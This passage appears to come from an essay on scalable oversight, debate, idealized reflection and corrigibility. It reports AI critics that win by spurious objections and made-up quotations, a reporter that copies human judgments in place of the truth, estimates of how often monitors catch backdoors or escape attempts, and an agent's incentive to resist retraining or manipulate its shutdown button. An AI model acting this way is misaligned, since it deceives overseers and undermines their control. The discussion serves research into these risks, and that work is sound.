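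Even with the limit, the critic did not become honest. The usual prompt told it to confirm correct solutions, but it was rewarded only when the judge rejected them, and late in training it rarely conceded. It pointed out real gaps in the reasoning but also quibbled over ambiguous wording in the problems. When the researchers weakened the judge by preventing it from reasoning at length, the critic made up quotations from the solver's work and the judge was easily swayed. Letting the solver reply with a rebuttal then greatly raised the solver's accuracy, almost to the level it had reached with the stronger judge and no rebuttal. With the stronger judge, a rebuttal made no difference, which fits Elasky and colleagues' finding.

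Critics did more damage in an experiment by Wells and colleagues (2026), which also used mathematics problems and a weaker AI judge. The solutions became more accurate over training, but the critic learned to win with spurious objections, and the judge's verdicts got worse. Kenton and colleagues point out that the model in that experiment could already solve most of its problems, so honest training had less room to improve it.

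Solutions could improve while the judge got worse because training depends on which solutions earn more reward than others, and a badly misled judge can still reward correct solutions more often than wrong ones. For example, if spurious objections leave a judge accepting only 20% of correct solutions and 5% of wrong ones, it rejects most correct solutions but still accepts them at four times the rate of wrong ones, so training still favors them.

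Researchers disagree about whether the critic needs training. Arcadia Alignment imitated training by generating 50 solutions to each problem and 50 critiques of each solution, then selecting the ones that did best with a weak judge. On programming tasks and formal proofs, selecting solutions by the judge's opinion alone led to overfitting, where the judge was convinced more often but fewer solutions were correct. Adding a critique reduced the overfitting, but selecting the most effective critiques didn't clearly help further. But Kenton and colleagues found in preliminary runs that a critic that didn't learn was no better than no critic. Arcadia Alignment tested only 28 questions in its main analysis and applied much weaker optimization pressure than full training would. Both results may be right, because a solver that trains for long enough could learn to get past any fixed critic.

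### A verdict as an estimate

Suppose an overseer wants to know what an ideal judge would conclude about the job-training report, and has a jury decide after a debate. If the jury is right 65% of the time, whether the report is sound or not, an overseer who was undecided should be 65% confident that the report is sound after the jury approves it. Those odds are only about two to one, so the jury's verdict is useful evidence but too weak to treat as the ideal judge's.

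Better debaters would reduce some of the error. Michael and colleagues traced 46% of the mistakes in their human debates to an honest debater who had missed an argument or a piece of evidence. In consultancies, where a single adviser argues unopposed, 52% of the mistakes came from advisers who obscured the evidence, and a more skillful adviser would do that better. So as AI systems improve, judges' accuracy in debates should improve relative to their accuracy in consultancies.

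Errors that come from the judge are harder to remove. In one of Kenton and colleagues' experiments, the critic easily learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones when rewarded for doing so, but improved only slowly when rewarded for bringing the judge to the correct verdict. The researchers suspect that the judge was too inconsistent to learn from, or too hard to persuade. An ideal judge would presumably have accepted a good explanation, so the obstacle in this case was the actual judge rather than the critic's knowledge.

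Adding more judges would not remove a bias that most of them share, such as a preference for long speeches. A developer can cancel some known biases, for instance by running each debate in both speaking orders. Unknown biases are more dangerous because debaters can learn to exploit them during training before the developer notices. Kenton and colleagues' critic was winning nearly everything, which led them to notice that it was exploiting the judge's preference for length. A critic that won only slightly too often would be harder to catch, especially on tasks without gold labels.

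A developer can measure a judge's accuracy on questions that have gold labels and hope that it carries over to similar questions that don't. In the job-training report, that might work for the question of whether the subgroup finding is sound. It can't be done for the question of whether the office should keep funding a program that helps most people a little and harms a few. Carro and colleagues left politically polarized topics out of their study because these often have no correct answer to score against. They plan to study those topics separately, using measures such as bias and fairness instead of accuracy.

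## Is there one idealized judgment, or does it depend on how one reflects?

No expert can write an answer key for the office's funding decision. The best answer available may be whatever the officials would conclude after reflecting well, but that standard requires a definition of reflecting well. Philosophers have proposed several definitions, each assuming different improvements to the person reflecting.

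### What each theory idealizes

Ideal observer theories define right and wrong by the reactions of an imaginary observer. In Roderick Firth's version, as the Swiss university EPFL summarizes it, the observer knows every nonmoral fact, perceives everything, is impartial, calm and consistent, and is otherwise a normal person. The observer's knowledge excludes moral facts because it would be circular to define rightness by the reactions of someone who already knew which acts were right. Firth took "this act is right" to mean roughly that any such observer would approve of it. If two qualified observers disagreed about an act, it would be neither right nor wrong, so the theory depends on their reacting alike.

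Ideal adviser theories ask what is good for a particular person. A simple version says it is whatever they would want if they knew all the facts. This explains why drinking a glass of bleach is bad for someone who thinks it is water. But *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV* (CEV stands for coherent extrapolated volition) points out that a fully informed moviegoer would not want to look up the showtimes, though looking them up is good for the actual moviegoer. Peter Railton's version avoids this problem by asking what the informed version of a person would want the actual person to want. Richard Brandt's version keeps the desires that would survive repeated, vivid exposure to the relevant facts. Michael Smith uses a fully informed and perfectly rational adviser to explain what people have reason to do, and expects all such advisers to agree.

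In John Rawls's method of reflective equilibrium, a person compares general principles with judgments about particular cases and, where they conflict, revises whichever seems less secure, until everything is consistent. The method does not specify how much weight a principle should get against a strong reaction to a case.

Coherent extrapolated volition idealizes the wishes of all humanity together. Yudkowsky (2004) proposed it in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* as the goal for a superintelligent AI and illustrated it with a man called Fred. Fred asks for box A because he thinks it holds a diamond, but the diamond is in box B, so a Fred who knew more would ask for box B. A Fred who thought faster would see simpler ways to get what he wants. Fred also wants to kill Steve out of hatred, yet he believes hatred never justifies killing and hopes to outgrow his hatred. If he were more the person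 he wishes he were, the plan would horrify him. The extrapolation also includes how people would influence one another as they matured together. The AI would act on the wishes that cohere across humanity. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* illustrates this coherence with the example that nearly everyone might object to being turned into paperclips without agreeing on the best pizza toppings.

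### Can one adviser judge every life?

An adviser with full information has to compare very different ways of living. Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argued that this is unworkable because people can judge some lives only by living them, and living one life can leave a person unable to experience another without bias. For example, somebody who has spent forty years in a monastery can't then find out what a gambler's life is like for a gambler.

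Sobel thought the most plausible remedy was amnesia. The adviser lives one life, forgets it, lives the next, and recovers all the memories at the end. But remembering life in a monastery alongside a thousand other lives may be nothing like having lived it, so the adviser could still misjudge it. The process might also drive the adviser mad. Even a sane adviser, used to a near-perfect existence, might see the ordinary person's life as we would see our own after severe brain damage, and recommend death. Because people's outlooks change, the same person would also have different advisers at twenty and at fifty, and they could disagree.

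Connie Rosati similarly argued that choosing between some lives requires becoming a different person. A life of sympathetic attention to others and one of resolute obtuseness, for example, each require sensibilities that the other destroys, whereas a person can try licorice ice cream and then peach without becoming someone else. According to the Brown Electronic Article Review Service, an adviser who could appreciate both lives would be so "chameleon-like" as to have no personality left with which to prefer either. The review also notes that Rosati did not show such an adviser to be impossible. That seems fair, since we may fail to imagine one only because our imagination is limited.

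*Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV* suggests replacing the single adviser with a parliament. A computer would simulate many versions of the person, extrapolated from different times and along different paths, and have them vote and trade. Nobody would need amnesia, and the votes would settle disagreements between the versions. But no member would have lived every life, so members could misjudge the lives they hadn't led. The article considers this tolerable because the parliament's job is to help an AI estimate what is good for someone, and an estimate can be useful without being perfect. Such errors are a more serious problem for a philosopher who wants to define a person's good as whatever the parliament decides.

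Most oversight requires much less than this. An overseer can see that a report left out 199 tests without having lived another life. But an official with a comfortable salary may not know what losing $5,000 a year is like for someone who earns $20,000, and that knowledge bears directly on the funding decision.

David Velleman objected to Brandt that the same fact may move a person differently depending on whether it is presented in words, pictures or figures. A debate judge, for example, might find the $5,000 loss worse when it is described as happening to a named person than when it appears in a table. Asking for "vivid" information favors the named person, but somebody could make the twenty people who each gained $300 vivid too, and the facts about the program don't determine how vivid each side should be.

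### One official, two verdicts

Suppose that for every participant who loses $5,000 a year, twenty others gain $300 each. The gains come to $6,000, so the group of 21 is $1,000 better off. The official finds two arguments convincing on first hearing. One is that the office should fund whatever does more good than harm in total. The other is that it should not make anybody much poorer to give other people small benefits.

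The official reflects by a rule that seems sensible. They accept an argument if it convinces them, and if a later argument conflicts with what they have accepted, they narrow the later one until it fits. If they hear the argument about totals first, they decide to fund the program, and then use the argument about serious losses only to break ties between programs with equal totals. If they hear the argument about serious losses first, they decide to stop the program, and then use totals only to choose among programs that leave nobody much poorer.

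In both cases the official has all the facts, has heard both arguments and ends up with consistent views, so checking for ignorance or contradiction would not show which verdict is mistaken. The official might do better to hear both arguments before accepting either, but would then need some way to weigh them, and the choice of weights would determine the verdict. Alternatively, they could keep revising earlier conclusions as well as later ones, as Rawls recommended. The two verdicts would then agree if one argument came to seem stronger regardless of which the official had heard first. But if the official were swayed by the latest convincing argument, the verdict would depend on when they stopped reflecting.

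### Order effects among philosophers

Real people show a similar pattern. In the Switch case, a runaway boxcar will kill five people unless somebody diverts it onto a side track, where it will kill one. In the Push case, the only way to save the five is to push a hiker with a heavy backpack into the boxcar's path. In Schwitzgebel's (2012) simplified account, people who see Push first call it bad and then judge Switch similarly bad, whereas people who see Switch first approve of it but still call Push bad and treat the two cases as different.

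Until the early 2010s, nearly all such experiments had tested people without training in philosophy. Defenders of philosophical method based the "expertise defense" on this fact, as Daily Nous' *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* describes. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, then found order effects of about the same size in professional philosophers as in non-philosophers.

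In *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman later tried to eliminate the effect. They recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 academics from other fields. Each participant rated Switch and either Push or Drop from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad). In Drop, a lever opens a trapdoor and drops someone in front of the boxcar.

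| Share giving both cases the same rating | Switch first | Switch second |
|---|---|---|
| All respondents, Push and Switch | 24% | 45% |
| All respondents, Drop and Switch | 46% | 70% |
| Philosophy professors specializing in ethics, either pair | 26% | 56% |
| Other philosophers, either pair | 42% | 52% |

Because the order was random, a difference of 21 percentage points on Push and Switch means that at least about a fifth of people would have answered differently if they had seen the cases in the opposite order. The average rating of Switch was 3.2 when it came first and 4.2 when it came second, on opposite sides of the midpoint between good and bad. The ethics specialists seemed more affected by order than their colleagues, but there were only 99 of them and the difference could be due to chance.

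Half the respondents were told to consider arguments on both sides and other ways of describing the case, and had to wait 15 seconds before answering. They took about twice as long as the others, with a median of 98 seconds on the first case compared with 49, but the order of the cases affected their answers just as much. The effect was also no smaller among philosophers who said they had held a stable opinion beforehand.

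Wording also affected the philosophers' judgments. When two responses to a disaster were described by how many people would die, 79% preferred the riskier one, compared with 32% when the descriptions gave the number saved. This is close to Velleman's worry, since both wordings were meant to convey the same facts.

The evidence that order affects general principles is weaker. In the 2012 study, the order of the cases also shifted which principles philosophers endorsed afterwards. One of these was the doctrine of double effect, the view that harming someone as a means is worse than harming them as a side effect. In the later study, philosophers endorsed the doctrine at about the same rate in either order, 59% after seeing Switch first and 62% after seeing it second.

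Schwitzgebel (2015) suggests that philosophers' judgments may be too unstable to support their theories. The conclusion about idealized judgment must be weaker, because 98 seconds is too short to count as reflection at length, and a week might have removed the order effect. Schwitzgebel and Cushman doubt that a leading specialist on these cases would reverse her view because of the order in which she saw them. Still, 77% of the philosophers already knew the trolley problem and the doctrine, so many had probably thought about them for far longer than a week, and familiarity didn't reduce the effect.

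### Reflection that changes what people care about

Christiano wanted the overseer to think for only a few hours, under normal conditions. He worried that people who thought for a very long time, or found themselves inside a thought experiment, could come to care less about the real world or become convinced that they were living in a simulation. A few hours leave less time for completely unexpected lines of thought, so the result is easier to predict.

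His plan to gradually introduce more powerful overseers makes each change easier to check, but small steps can still add up to a long reflection. Even if each overseer approves the next, the last may care about things the first would have found baffling, and early improvements could affect what the last overseer is like.

Wei Dai pointed out that even the modest version requires the AI to get a lot right. It has to learn, or have somebody specify, what "considered it at length" means, including how this particular person would want to reflect. It also needs an accurate model of the person as they are now, because a good procedure applied to an inaccurate model won't give that person's verdict. An AI could understand what its user wants today and still extrapolate in a way the user would reject. Ratings offer little help because they record what people approve of and seldom how they think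 they should reach their judgments.

Christiano later distinguished preferences-as-elicited, which are what people say they want when asked, from preferences-on-reflection. He allowed that the two could differ greatly, for instance if a person's reflective self turned out to be selfish and hostile to what the person values now. He still thought some process of reflection was the best mechanism anyone could hope for, because any better way of finding out what people really want could become part of the process. That may be true, but it leaves open which process to use.

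### Why defer to a hypothetical self?

Suppose a year among the people who lost money would leave the official unable to support any policy that makes a poor person poorer, and a year in the finance ministry would have the opposite effect. Neither year would teach the official anything false. The official can foresee both changes today and still not know which would count as learning and which as a kind of damage.

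If the right policy is whatever reflection leads to, no outside fact can settle the disagreement between the official's two possible future selves. Asking them doesn't help either. The one who had spent a year with the participants would probably be glad of it and think the ministry had made the other callous, while the other would think the first had become sentimental. People would approve of many procedures after going through them, including some that we would call brainwashing.

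It is also hard to say where reflection should stop. If a judgment reached after a month of thought takes precedence over one reached after a day, a judgment reached after two months seems to take precedence over both, and one could always ask whether people would still endorse the result after a longer or better-staffed inquiry.

Rosati doubted that fully informed judgments have authority over us at all. Beaulieu explains her objection in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*. Rosati argued that these theories identify a person with their current motivations, whereas people also have ideals about who to become that may conflict with those motivations. Beaulieu replies that ideals are part of a person's motivations, so an informed self can take them into account. This answers the charge that the theories ignore ideals, but the official may have two ideals, compassion and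 even-handedness, that support different years.

A natural conclusion is that hypothetical selves are advisers whom the present person may trust to different degrees. The official might give great weight to a self who had read the logs, and much less to one who had become incomprehensible after a century of thought. On this view, part of reflection is deciding what to value, and predicting the official's decision is no substitute for the official making it. People could still be plainly mistaken about how to get what they already want, like the person reaching for the bleach.

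### Acting where procedures agree

Perhaps most reasonable procedures for reflection lead to the same answers on most practical questions. They probably do for the job-training report. The official should conclude that the subgroup finding is weak evidence whether they learn of the 199 discarded tests on Monday or Friday, from a statistician or from the logs. Different procedures are also likely to give the same answer on a few questions of value, such as whether to fund a program that makes everybody poorer.

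We have less reason to expect convergence when the reflection is long and the question is about values. A post titled *CEV* argues that people's wishes about who they want to be differ more than their everyday preferences, so coherence gets harder to reach with further extrapolation. It suggests combining people's preferences before extrapolating them, though the order of these steps could also affect the result. Even convergence would not prove that the judgment is right. If all thorough procedures included trying a powerfully addictive drug, they might converge on wanting it. A commenter on *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV* similarly argues that an addicted future self would think heroin a great idea, but that this is no reason to supply it.

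Yudkowsky did not assume that people's extrapolated wishes would converge. He proposed measuring how unpredictable an extrapolated wish is (its "spread"), how far it contradicts itself ("muddle"), and how hard it would be to explain to the present person ("distance"). Where humanity's wishes diverge, the AI should leave options open, and if they are too chaotic to extrapolate, it should ask a programmer or shut down safely. Preventing something would take less agreement than bringing it about. For example, if our distant descendants had an 80% chance of valuing cheesecake enormously, for reasons we can't grasp, Yudkowsky thought this might be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake but probably a good reason to stop anyone destroying the cheesecakes that exist. *What I Think, If Not Why* describes a similar aim of superposing the possible reflective equilibria of the whole species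 and acting on whatever has the most coherent support.

This is the most useful of the replies, but it has problems. Somebody has to choose which procedures count, and if the list includes brainwashing, the procedures will agree on nothing. Strict unanimity is also fragile. If each procedure independently reaches the usual answer 95% of the time, ten of them will all reach it only about 60% of the time. Doing nothing is not always neutral, either. If the program's funding lapses in June unless the office renews it, waiting for the procedures to agree means ending the program.

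### Choosing a procedure, or averaging over several

The official could instead choose how to reflect. This respects the person whose judgment it is, and Yudkowsky built it into his proposal by asking that people's wishes be extrapolated in the way they would want. Between humans, he would extrapolate a friend's wishes no further than the friend would readily accept, because people are bad at extrapolating one another and too fond of interfering. If the friend has heard the argument and still disagrees, the friend's view stands.

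This is attractive for decisions that mainly affect the chooser. It works less well if the official is torn about how to reflect, since they would need a procedure for choosing the procedure. People can also choose badly, for example by refusing to hear anything that might change their minds. And an office has several officials, whose decision mostly affects people outside it. A participant who stands to lose $5,000 could reasonably object to a procedure that consults only the finance ministry.

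Another reply is that the official could treat the disagreement as uncertainty, give each of the two verdicts a weight of one half, and choose whatever does best on average. On the first view, funding the program is worth $1,000 for each group of 21 people. On the second, it wrongs one person in each group, and averaging requires a figure for how bad that is. The official should fund the program if the wrong counts as less than $1,000 and stop if it counts as more, but neither view provides the figure. The weights are also hard to interpret, because a probability of one half normally means that there is a fact the official doesn't know. If both verdicts are equally what the official would think on reflection, the weights only record how much influence each verdict gets. Delegates for each view could bargain in a parliament without a common unit, but somebody would still have to allot the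 seats and write the voting rules.

An overseer can at least find out which answers depend on how people reflect. A developer could give two groups of officials the same facts and arguments in opposite orders, with a week to deliberate instead of 98 seconds. If both groups reject the subgroup finding, an AI that predicts their considered judgment has a definite answer to predict. If one group would fund the program and the other would end it, the AI would need to know which order the office wants before it could predict a verdict.

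## Do systems more capable than their overseers need an idealized standard?

Idealized judgment depends so much on how people reflect that a developer might prefer to do without it and rely on what overseers approve of now. The argument that this cannot work for very capable systems has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Some actions of such systems have effects that overseers cannot evaluate.
2. The overseers' actual approval of those actions is absent or unreliable.
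3. Some of those actions are still better than others.
4. So what makes one of them correct must be something other than actual approval.

An agent that says a bridge will hold is correct if the bridge holds, so "correct" need not mean what overseers would approve of on reflection.

### How solid are the premises?

Overseers can fail to evaluate an action for different reasons. They may lack an observation, as astronomers did after inferring Neptune's position from the orbit of Uranus but before anyone had seen it through a telescope. Or they may have the observation but be unable to interpret it, like a drone operator who receives the drone's laser-scanner readings but can't tell what objects they show. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) uses both examples. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) suggests that AI's advantage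 over people probably lies less in computation than in learning facts that people haven't learned. Sometimes people could evaluate the action, but doing so would cost too much.

Missing approval is the easier half of the second premise to handle, because a developer can treat an overseer's "I can't tell" as a refusal. The system then takes only actions its overseers understand. This is safe but gives up much of the system's value, and *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) expects strong incentives to build systems without this restriction if those systems work better.

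Unreliable approval can be good enough when the errors are random. In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) tried to deal with systematic errors too. They rewarded a model for agreeing with users about simple sums, even when the users were wrong, and each time gave it a label describing how suggestible its evaluator was. They then tested it with a label it had never seen in training, for an evaluator who was not suggestible at all. Its rate of false agreement was 21.6%, compared with 47.9% for a model trained without labels, although three of the nine runs failed to learn from the labels. The method requires developers to describe the evaluator's flaws, so it helps little with mistakes nobody has noticed.

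The third premise is straightforward when a fact settles the question. But when one action helps some people and another helps others, which is better depends on someone's values, and reflecting on those values may change the answer.

### Keeping the gap small

A developer might avoid the problem by keeping each overseer slightly more capable than the agent it supervises. A person oversees a weak agent, then uses that agent's help to oversee a stronger one, as in iterated amplification. At every stage, an actual overseer rates work it can understand.

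Leike describes the stages as levels. People can evaluate a level-one task alone, and a level-two task with an assistant trained only on level one. But nobody has a good way to tell which level a task is on. A system might recognize a level-four task when training covers only level three, and behave badly on it without penalty.

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, estimated how well oversight might work through a chain in which each overseer is slightly weaker than the system it checks. A system that passes becomes the overseer of the next one. Every check has to succeed, so the chain's chance of success is the product of the chances of success at each step.

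They had language models play four games and gave each model one Elo rating as an overseer and another as an opponent. Elo ratings come from chess, and the overseer's chance of winning is

p = 1 / (1 + 10^((opponent's rating − overseer's rating)/400)).

An overseer rated 400 points below its opponent therefore wins about 9% of the time. The researchers then fitted lines showing how each rating rises with a model's general ability, as measured by its score on the public ranking Chatbot Arena. From these lines they calculated the best number of steps and the chance of success when the final system is 400 points more capable than the first overseer:

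| Game | The overseer's task | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Five villagers must find the killer among them | 13.5% |
| Debate | A judge must pick the right side | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | An auditor must spot a hidden fault in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | A monitor must stop a fictional AI from escaping | 9.4% |

These chances generally fall as the gap widens. Debate has by far the highest rate, but its 51.7% is barely better than the 50% a judge would get by guessing. For comparison, US regulators want nuclear reactors to suffer core damage less than once in 10,000 years of operation.

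More steps help only if catching a bad system is easier than evading detection when the overseer and the system are equally capable. Suppose skill at both tasks rises point for point with general ability, and an overseer has a 600-point advantage over an equally capable system. If the final system is 1,000 points more capable than the first overseer, a single check succeeds 9% of the time. Five steps of 200 points leave each overseer with a 400-point advantage, so each check succeeds 91% of the time and all five succeed 62%. But if overseers have no advantage at equal ability, splitting a 400-point gap into two steps lowers the chance of success from 9% to 6%.

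In debate, more capable judges did better on the main dataset, but more capable debaters were no better at winning. In Backdoor Code, general ability helped the attackers more than the auditors. More capable attackers were more likely to write backdoors that worked, but were no better at hiding them.

These figures are rough because Engels and colleagues never ran a whole chain, and their calculation assumes that the steps are independent. All the overseers were models, and their opponents had been prompted to deceive them.

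The games also needed a standard beyond the overseer's opinion. A program contains a working backdoor if it gives the wrong output on the attacker's chosen input, whether or not the auditor notices. A chain of overseers is a way to meet such a standard, and the developer still needs the standard to tell whether the chain worked. For questions of value, the chain would hand the first overseer's judgment to a series of successors, which is itself a kind of long reflection.

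### Too many actions to check

Buck Shlegeris, who worked with Christiano on iterated amplification, thinks that discussions of oversight focus too much on actions that nobody could ever understand. He considers it a more central problem that AI systems will take very many actions, each of which people could judge if they spent long enough on it.

Suppose a coding agent submits a change to a company's software. A reviewer could study the code, the agent's tests and the record of its actions, and eventually find out whether the change adds a security hole. The reviewer only has to know how good this change is, not what the best possible one would be. But if the agent submits a million changes a year and the company can pay for 10,000 hours of review, reviewers can spend 36 seconds on each change, or an hour each on 1% of them. On this view, scalable oversight should improve the judgments that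 the company gets from those hours.

Shlegeris expects much of the danger to come from early systems that aren't much smarter than people. It seems implausible that their dangerous actions would escape a review that used the project's entire budget, but quite plausible that they would escape a 36-second one. If larger models learn more from each rating, developers might also do better to collect fewer, much more expensive ones. However, agents may have to wait for slow reviews.

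Overseers may not review AI work even when they have the capacity to. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) defines the "oversight gap" as the difference between the oversight AI research needs and the oversight it gets, and notes that companies may skip reviews because of cost or negligence. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* found no work on scaling human oversight to large volumes of AI output.

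This view still uses an idealized judgment, the verdict a reviewer would reach after a thorough investigation. But the idealization is small, and a developer can observe that verdict by paying for thorough reviews of a random sample, then compare them with the cheaper reviews. Nobody can observe the verdict a reviewer would reach after unlimited reflection. A 1% sample would reveal a common fault but would probably miss a single disastrous change. Some actions might also be so subtle that a proper review would cost more than the whole project, and then it would not matter whether people could understand them in principle.

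### Judging by results

An overseer who can't follow a chess program's strategy can still see who won. Leike calls this an easy case for evaluation, because a developer can reward wins and ignore how the program got them. The office could similarly reward an agent for job-training programs that raise participants' earnings five years later.

The rules of chess define success completely, but for the training program, somebody has to decide whether higher average earnings make up for a few large losses. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) examines training on signals from the environment. It concludes that moving beyond human supervision does not remove human intent, and that how far such signals scale depends on how valid and independent the evidence is. A capable agent could also tamper with the records of participants' earnings, and the office would then reward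 it for good results that never happened.

### The diamond in the vault

*Eliciting latent knowledge* is about this kind of interference. Christiano and colleagues imagine an AI that controls the machinery in a vault full of sensors, built to protect a diamond. Its predictor takes a possible sequence of actions and predicts what the vault's camera will show. People rate the predicted videos, and the AI carries out the sequence whose video they would rate highest.

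Some sequences of actions are too complicated for people to follow. One might let a thief take the diamond and leave a picture of it in front of the camera, so that the video would look perfect. But to predict that video correctly, the predictor must in some sense have computed that the camera would be showing a picture. If people could access this information, they could reject the plan themselves, without a hypothetical overseer.

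The obvious method is to train another part of the AI, the reporter, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" using the predictor's internal computations. People can supply correct answers only for easy cases, so the developer trains on those and hopes the reporter will also answer hard ones honestly. Two different reporters would pass this training. The "direct translator" translates what the predictor has computed into human terms. The "human simulator" predicts what a person would believe after watching the video. They agree on every easy case, but when the thief leaves a picture, the direct translator answers "no" and the human simulator answers "yes". If the people labeling the training data make any mistakes, training will favor the human simulator, because it copies them.

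The human simulator predicts people's actual judgment, and having it predict a more idealized judgment would not necessarily solve the problem. Christiano and colleagues consider giving people AI assistants that help them do science faster, and assume that methods like debate and amplification make these assistants honest. A reporter could still learn to simulate the best-informed person this process can produce. The predictor may have learned facts that even this person doesn't know, because training a network to make predictions can take far fewer resources than finding an explanation that people understand. For instance, a future model might predict how proteins fold with a fraction of the compute needed by a model that could explain why. The vault's AI might similarly use a fact about transistors that no feasible amount of science would uncover.

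In a related result, Friedl and colleagues proved that no training method that relies on feedback and depends only on an AI's behavior can guarantee an honest AI, even if all the feedback is correct. An AI that simulates the evaluation can behave identically to an honest one throughout training. The theorem does not show that honesty is unlikely, and it does not rule out methods that examine a model's internal workings. Researchers are still building ways to test such methods. In *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Finke (2026) trained models to find security flaws in code but withhold them when the overseer seemed not to know the answer. Other researchers can use these models to test whether their methods extract what the models know.

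### The idealization that remains

Even a perfect reporter would answer only what Christiano and colleagues call narrow questions, such as whether the diamond is in the room. These questions are about concrete things and have clear answers. The reporter would not answer how good a plan's consequences will be over the next century, because that may depend on ideas nobody has had yet.

For plans like that, they sketch a chain of delegation. A person uses the AI's honest answers to compare the people they could hand the decision to, usually versions of themselves a day later. The person might prefer a version who had eaten to one who had missed a meal. That delegate chooses the next in the same way, and so on, until a much wiser delegate rates the original plan. Most of these people will never exist, so the AI has to predict their choices. The final rating is an idealized judgment, reached through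 reflection over many ordinary days.

The AI could keep people safe, gather resources for them and wait for real people to work out what they want, without having to predict the last delegate's values in any detail. This is much less demanding than computing humanity's considered values in advance, but it assumes that waiting will lead to a good outcome.

Subtle manipulation could undermine an idealized standard. Christiano and colleagues imagine an advertisement that leads a viewer to decide, five years later, to spend their life making paperclips, though no step along the way looks wrong. They suggest comparing this person with versions who saw other innocent-looking advertisements. If hardly any of them came to love paperclips, the AI should discount the one who did. But unusual conclusions can also be right. In another of their examples, most kinds of atmosphere slowly drive people mad,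 so going by the average would favor mad judgments over those of sane people breathing normal air. The AI would therefore also need some idea of the conditions under which people reflect well.

### What a debate safety case assumes about people

In a safety case, a developer sets out the reasons and evidence for believing that people can safely use a system in a particular setting. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, outline one for an agent that does AI research inside a sealed data center. Developers train the agent through debate and keep training it while it works. As in the usual theory of debate, the agent's answers should match those of an ideal computation M, which here would follow every argument and counterargument and put each final question to a simulated human judge. The case has to argue that M's answers would mostly be true.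 That requires four assumptions:

| Assumption | How it could fail |
|---|---|
| People's verdicts on the final questions have limited systematic error | Judges share biases that nobody has noticed |
| The simulated judge copies people with limited systematic error | The simulation misrepresents them, perhaps in collusion with the agent |
| Splitting questions into arguments tends to lead to the truth | A term changes meaning between sub-claims, or good research taste can't be defended step by step |
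| Small changes in the input probabilities don't change M's answer | Many real questions may be too finely balanced |

Buhl and colleagues propose supporting the first assumption with trial debates that compare people's verdicts with known answers in fields such as mathematics. They acknowledge that the results may not carry over to other fields, and that nobody knows how low systematic error must be. They expect good human input to be one of the hardest parts of the case to secure, and they leave the evidence for the fourth assumption blank.

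The case also depends on a low-stakes setting, where a few bad actions can't cause a catastrophe. A research paper from the data center has to pass several debates before anybody uses it, but these could all miss the same flaw if the judges share a blind spot. A paper can also mislead people without saying anything false, as the job-training report did. Holland and colleagues similarly warn that a debate can verify the right claim while leading the judge to interpret the evidence in a way that suits the debater.

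All these assumptions concern accuracy. Buhl and colleagues measure people's errors against reality and exclude questions that involve value judgments, partly because they expect less systematic bias on the remaining questions. If the assumptions hold, the case gives developers a reason to trust an agent's findings without having to determine what anybody would value on reflection.

### Where considered values are needed

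Better information is enough when the overseer already knows what they want and lacks only a fact. The vault's owner wants the diamond to stay there, the software company wants no security holes, and the office wants to know whether the subgroup finding is sound. More capable systems will make such facts harder to obtain, perhaps much harder, but that is no reason to replace the overseer's values with those of a hypothetical successor.

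The office's funding decision depends on values, but it doesn't necessarily require an idealized standard either. Once the officials know who gains and who loses, the agent can leave the choice to them. They may choose badly, but the agent can at least observe their actual, informed decision.

An account of considered values becomes necessary when the agent can't hand the question back. It might have to make thousands of trade-offs a day between one group's safety and another's income, or choose a plan whose main effects will come long after the officials have gone. It may also have to choose between actions that would change what people want, such as adopting one of two school curricula that would produce adults with different ideals. Today's parents would favor one set of values, and the future adults would favor whichever set the agent had already given them. Even with complete information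 about both curricula, the agent would not know whose approval should count. It could postpone some of these decisions and remain corrigible in the meantime, but children already in school need a curriculum now.

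## Is it enough for an AI to accept correction from its actual overseers?

If overseers can always correct an agent, the agent may not need to know what they would conclude on reflection. For example, an office that discovers its agent has been leaving out failed tests can retrain it. Researchers call an agent corrigible if it accepts and assists correction from the people designated to correct it, but they disagree about how much "assists" should cover.

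### Tolerating correction and keeping people in control

*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) sets out four minimum conditions for a corrigible agent. The agent must tolerate, and preferably assist, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off. It must not manipulate or deceive them. If a safety measure such as a shutdown button breaks, the agent should repair it or at least tell the programmers. It must preserve their ability to correct it, even when it modifies itself or builds other agents.

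Almost any goal gives an agent a reason to break these conditions. An agent that maximizes participants' earnings will expect lower earnings if the office retrains it to care about something else. It therefore has a reason to prevent the retraining, even if it understands that the office never meant it to maximize earnings.

Rewarding the agent for shutting down can give it a reason to influence whether people press its shutdown button. Suppose it expects 10 points from continuing its work. If shutting down earns 5, it gains by keeping people away from the button, and if shutting down earns 15, it gains by alarming them into pressing it. Penalties for deception don't remove the problem, because the agent still benefits from finding ways to mislead people that the penalty's definition doesn't cover. Soares and colleagues compare such penalties to a refrigerating element added to a toaster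 to stop it burning bread.

In a 2017 post also titled *Corrigibility*, Christiano used the word much more broadly. He wanted AI systems that would help him find out whether he had built the right AI, correct his mistakes, stay informed, make better decisions and keep effective control of his resources. His agent would act on its overseer's short-term preferences, so it would need no special mechanism for this. It would switch off when the overseer pressed the button because the overseer wanted it to.

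Christiano thought such preferences would be easy to learn, since it doesn't take a detailed model of someone to predict that they don't want to be lied to. If an agent considers an action because it would manipulate the overseer, it should be able to predict that the overseer would object. This argument is more convincing for deliberate manipulation than for judge hacking, which doesn't require the agent to consider the judge.

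### A target that repairs itself

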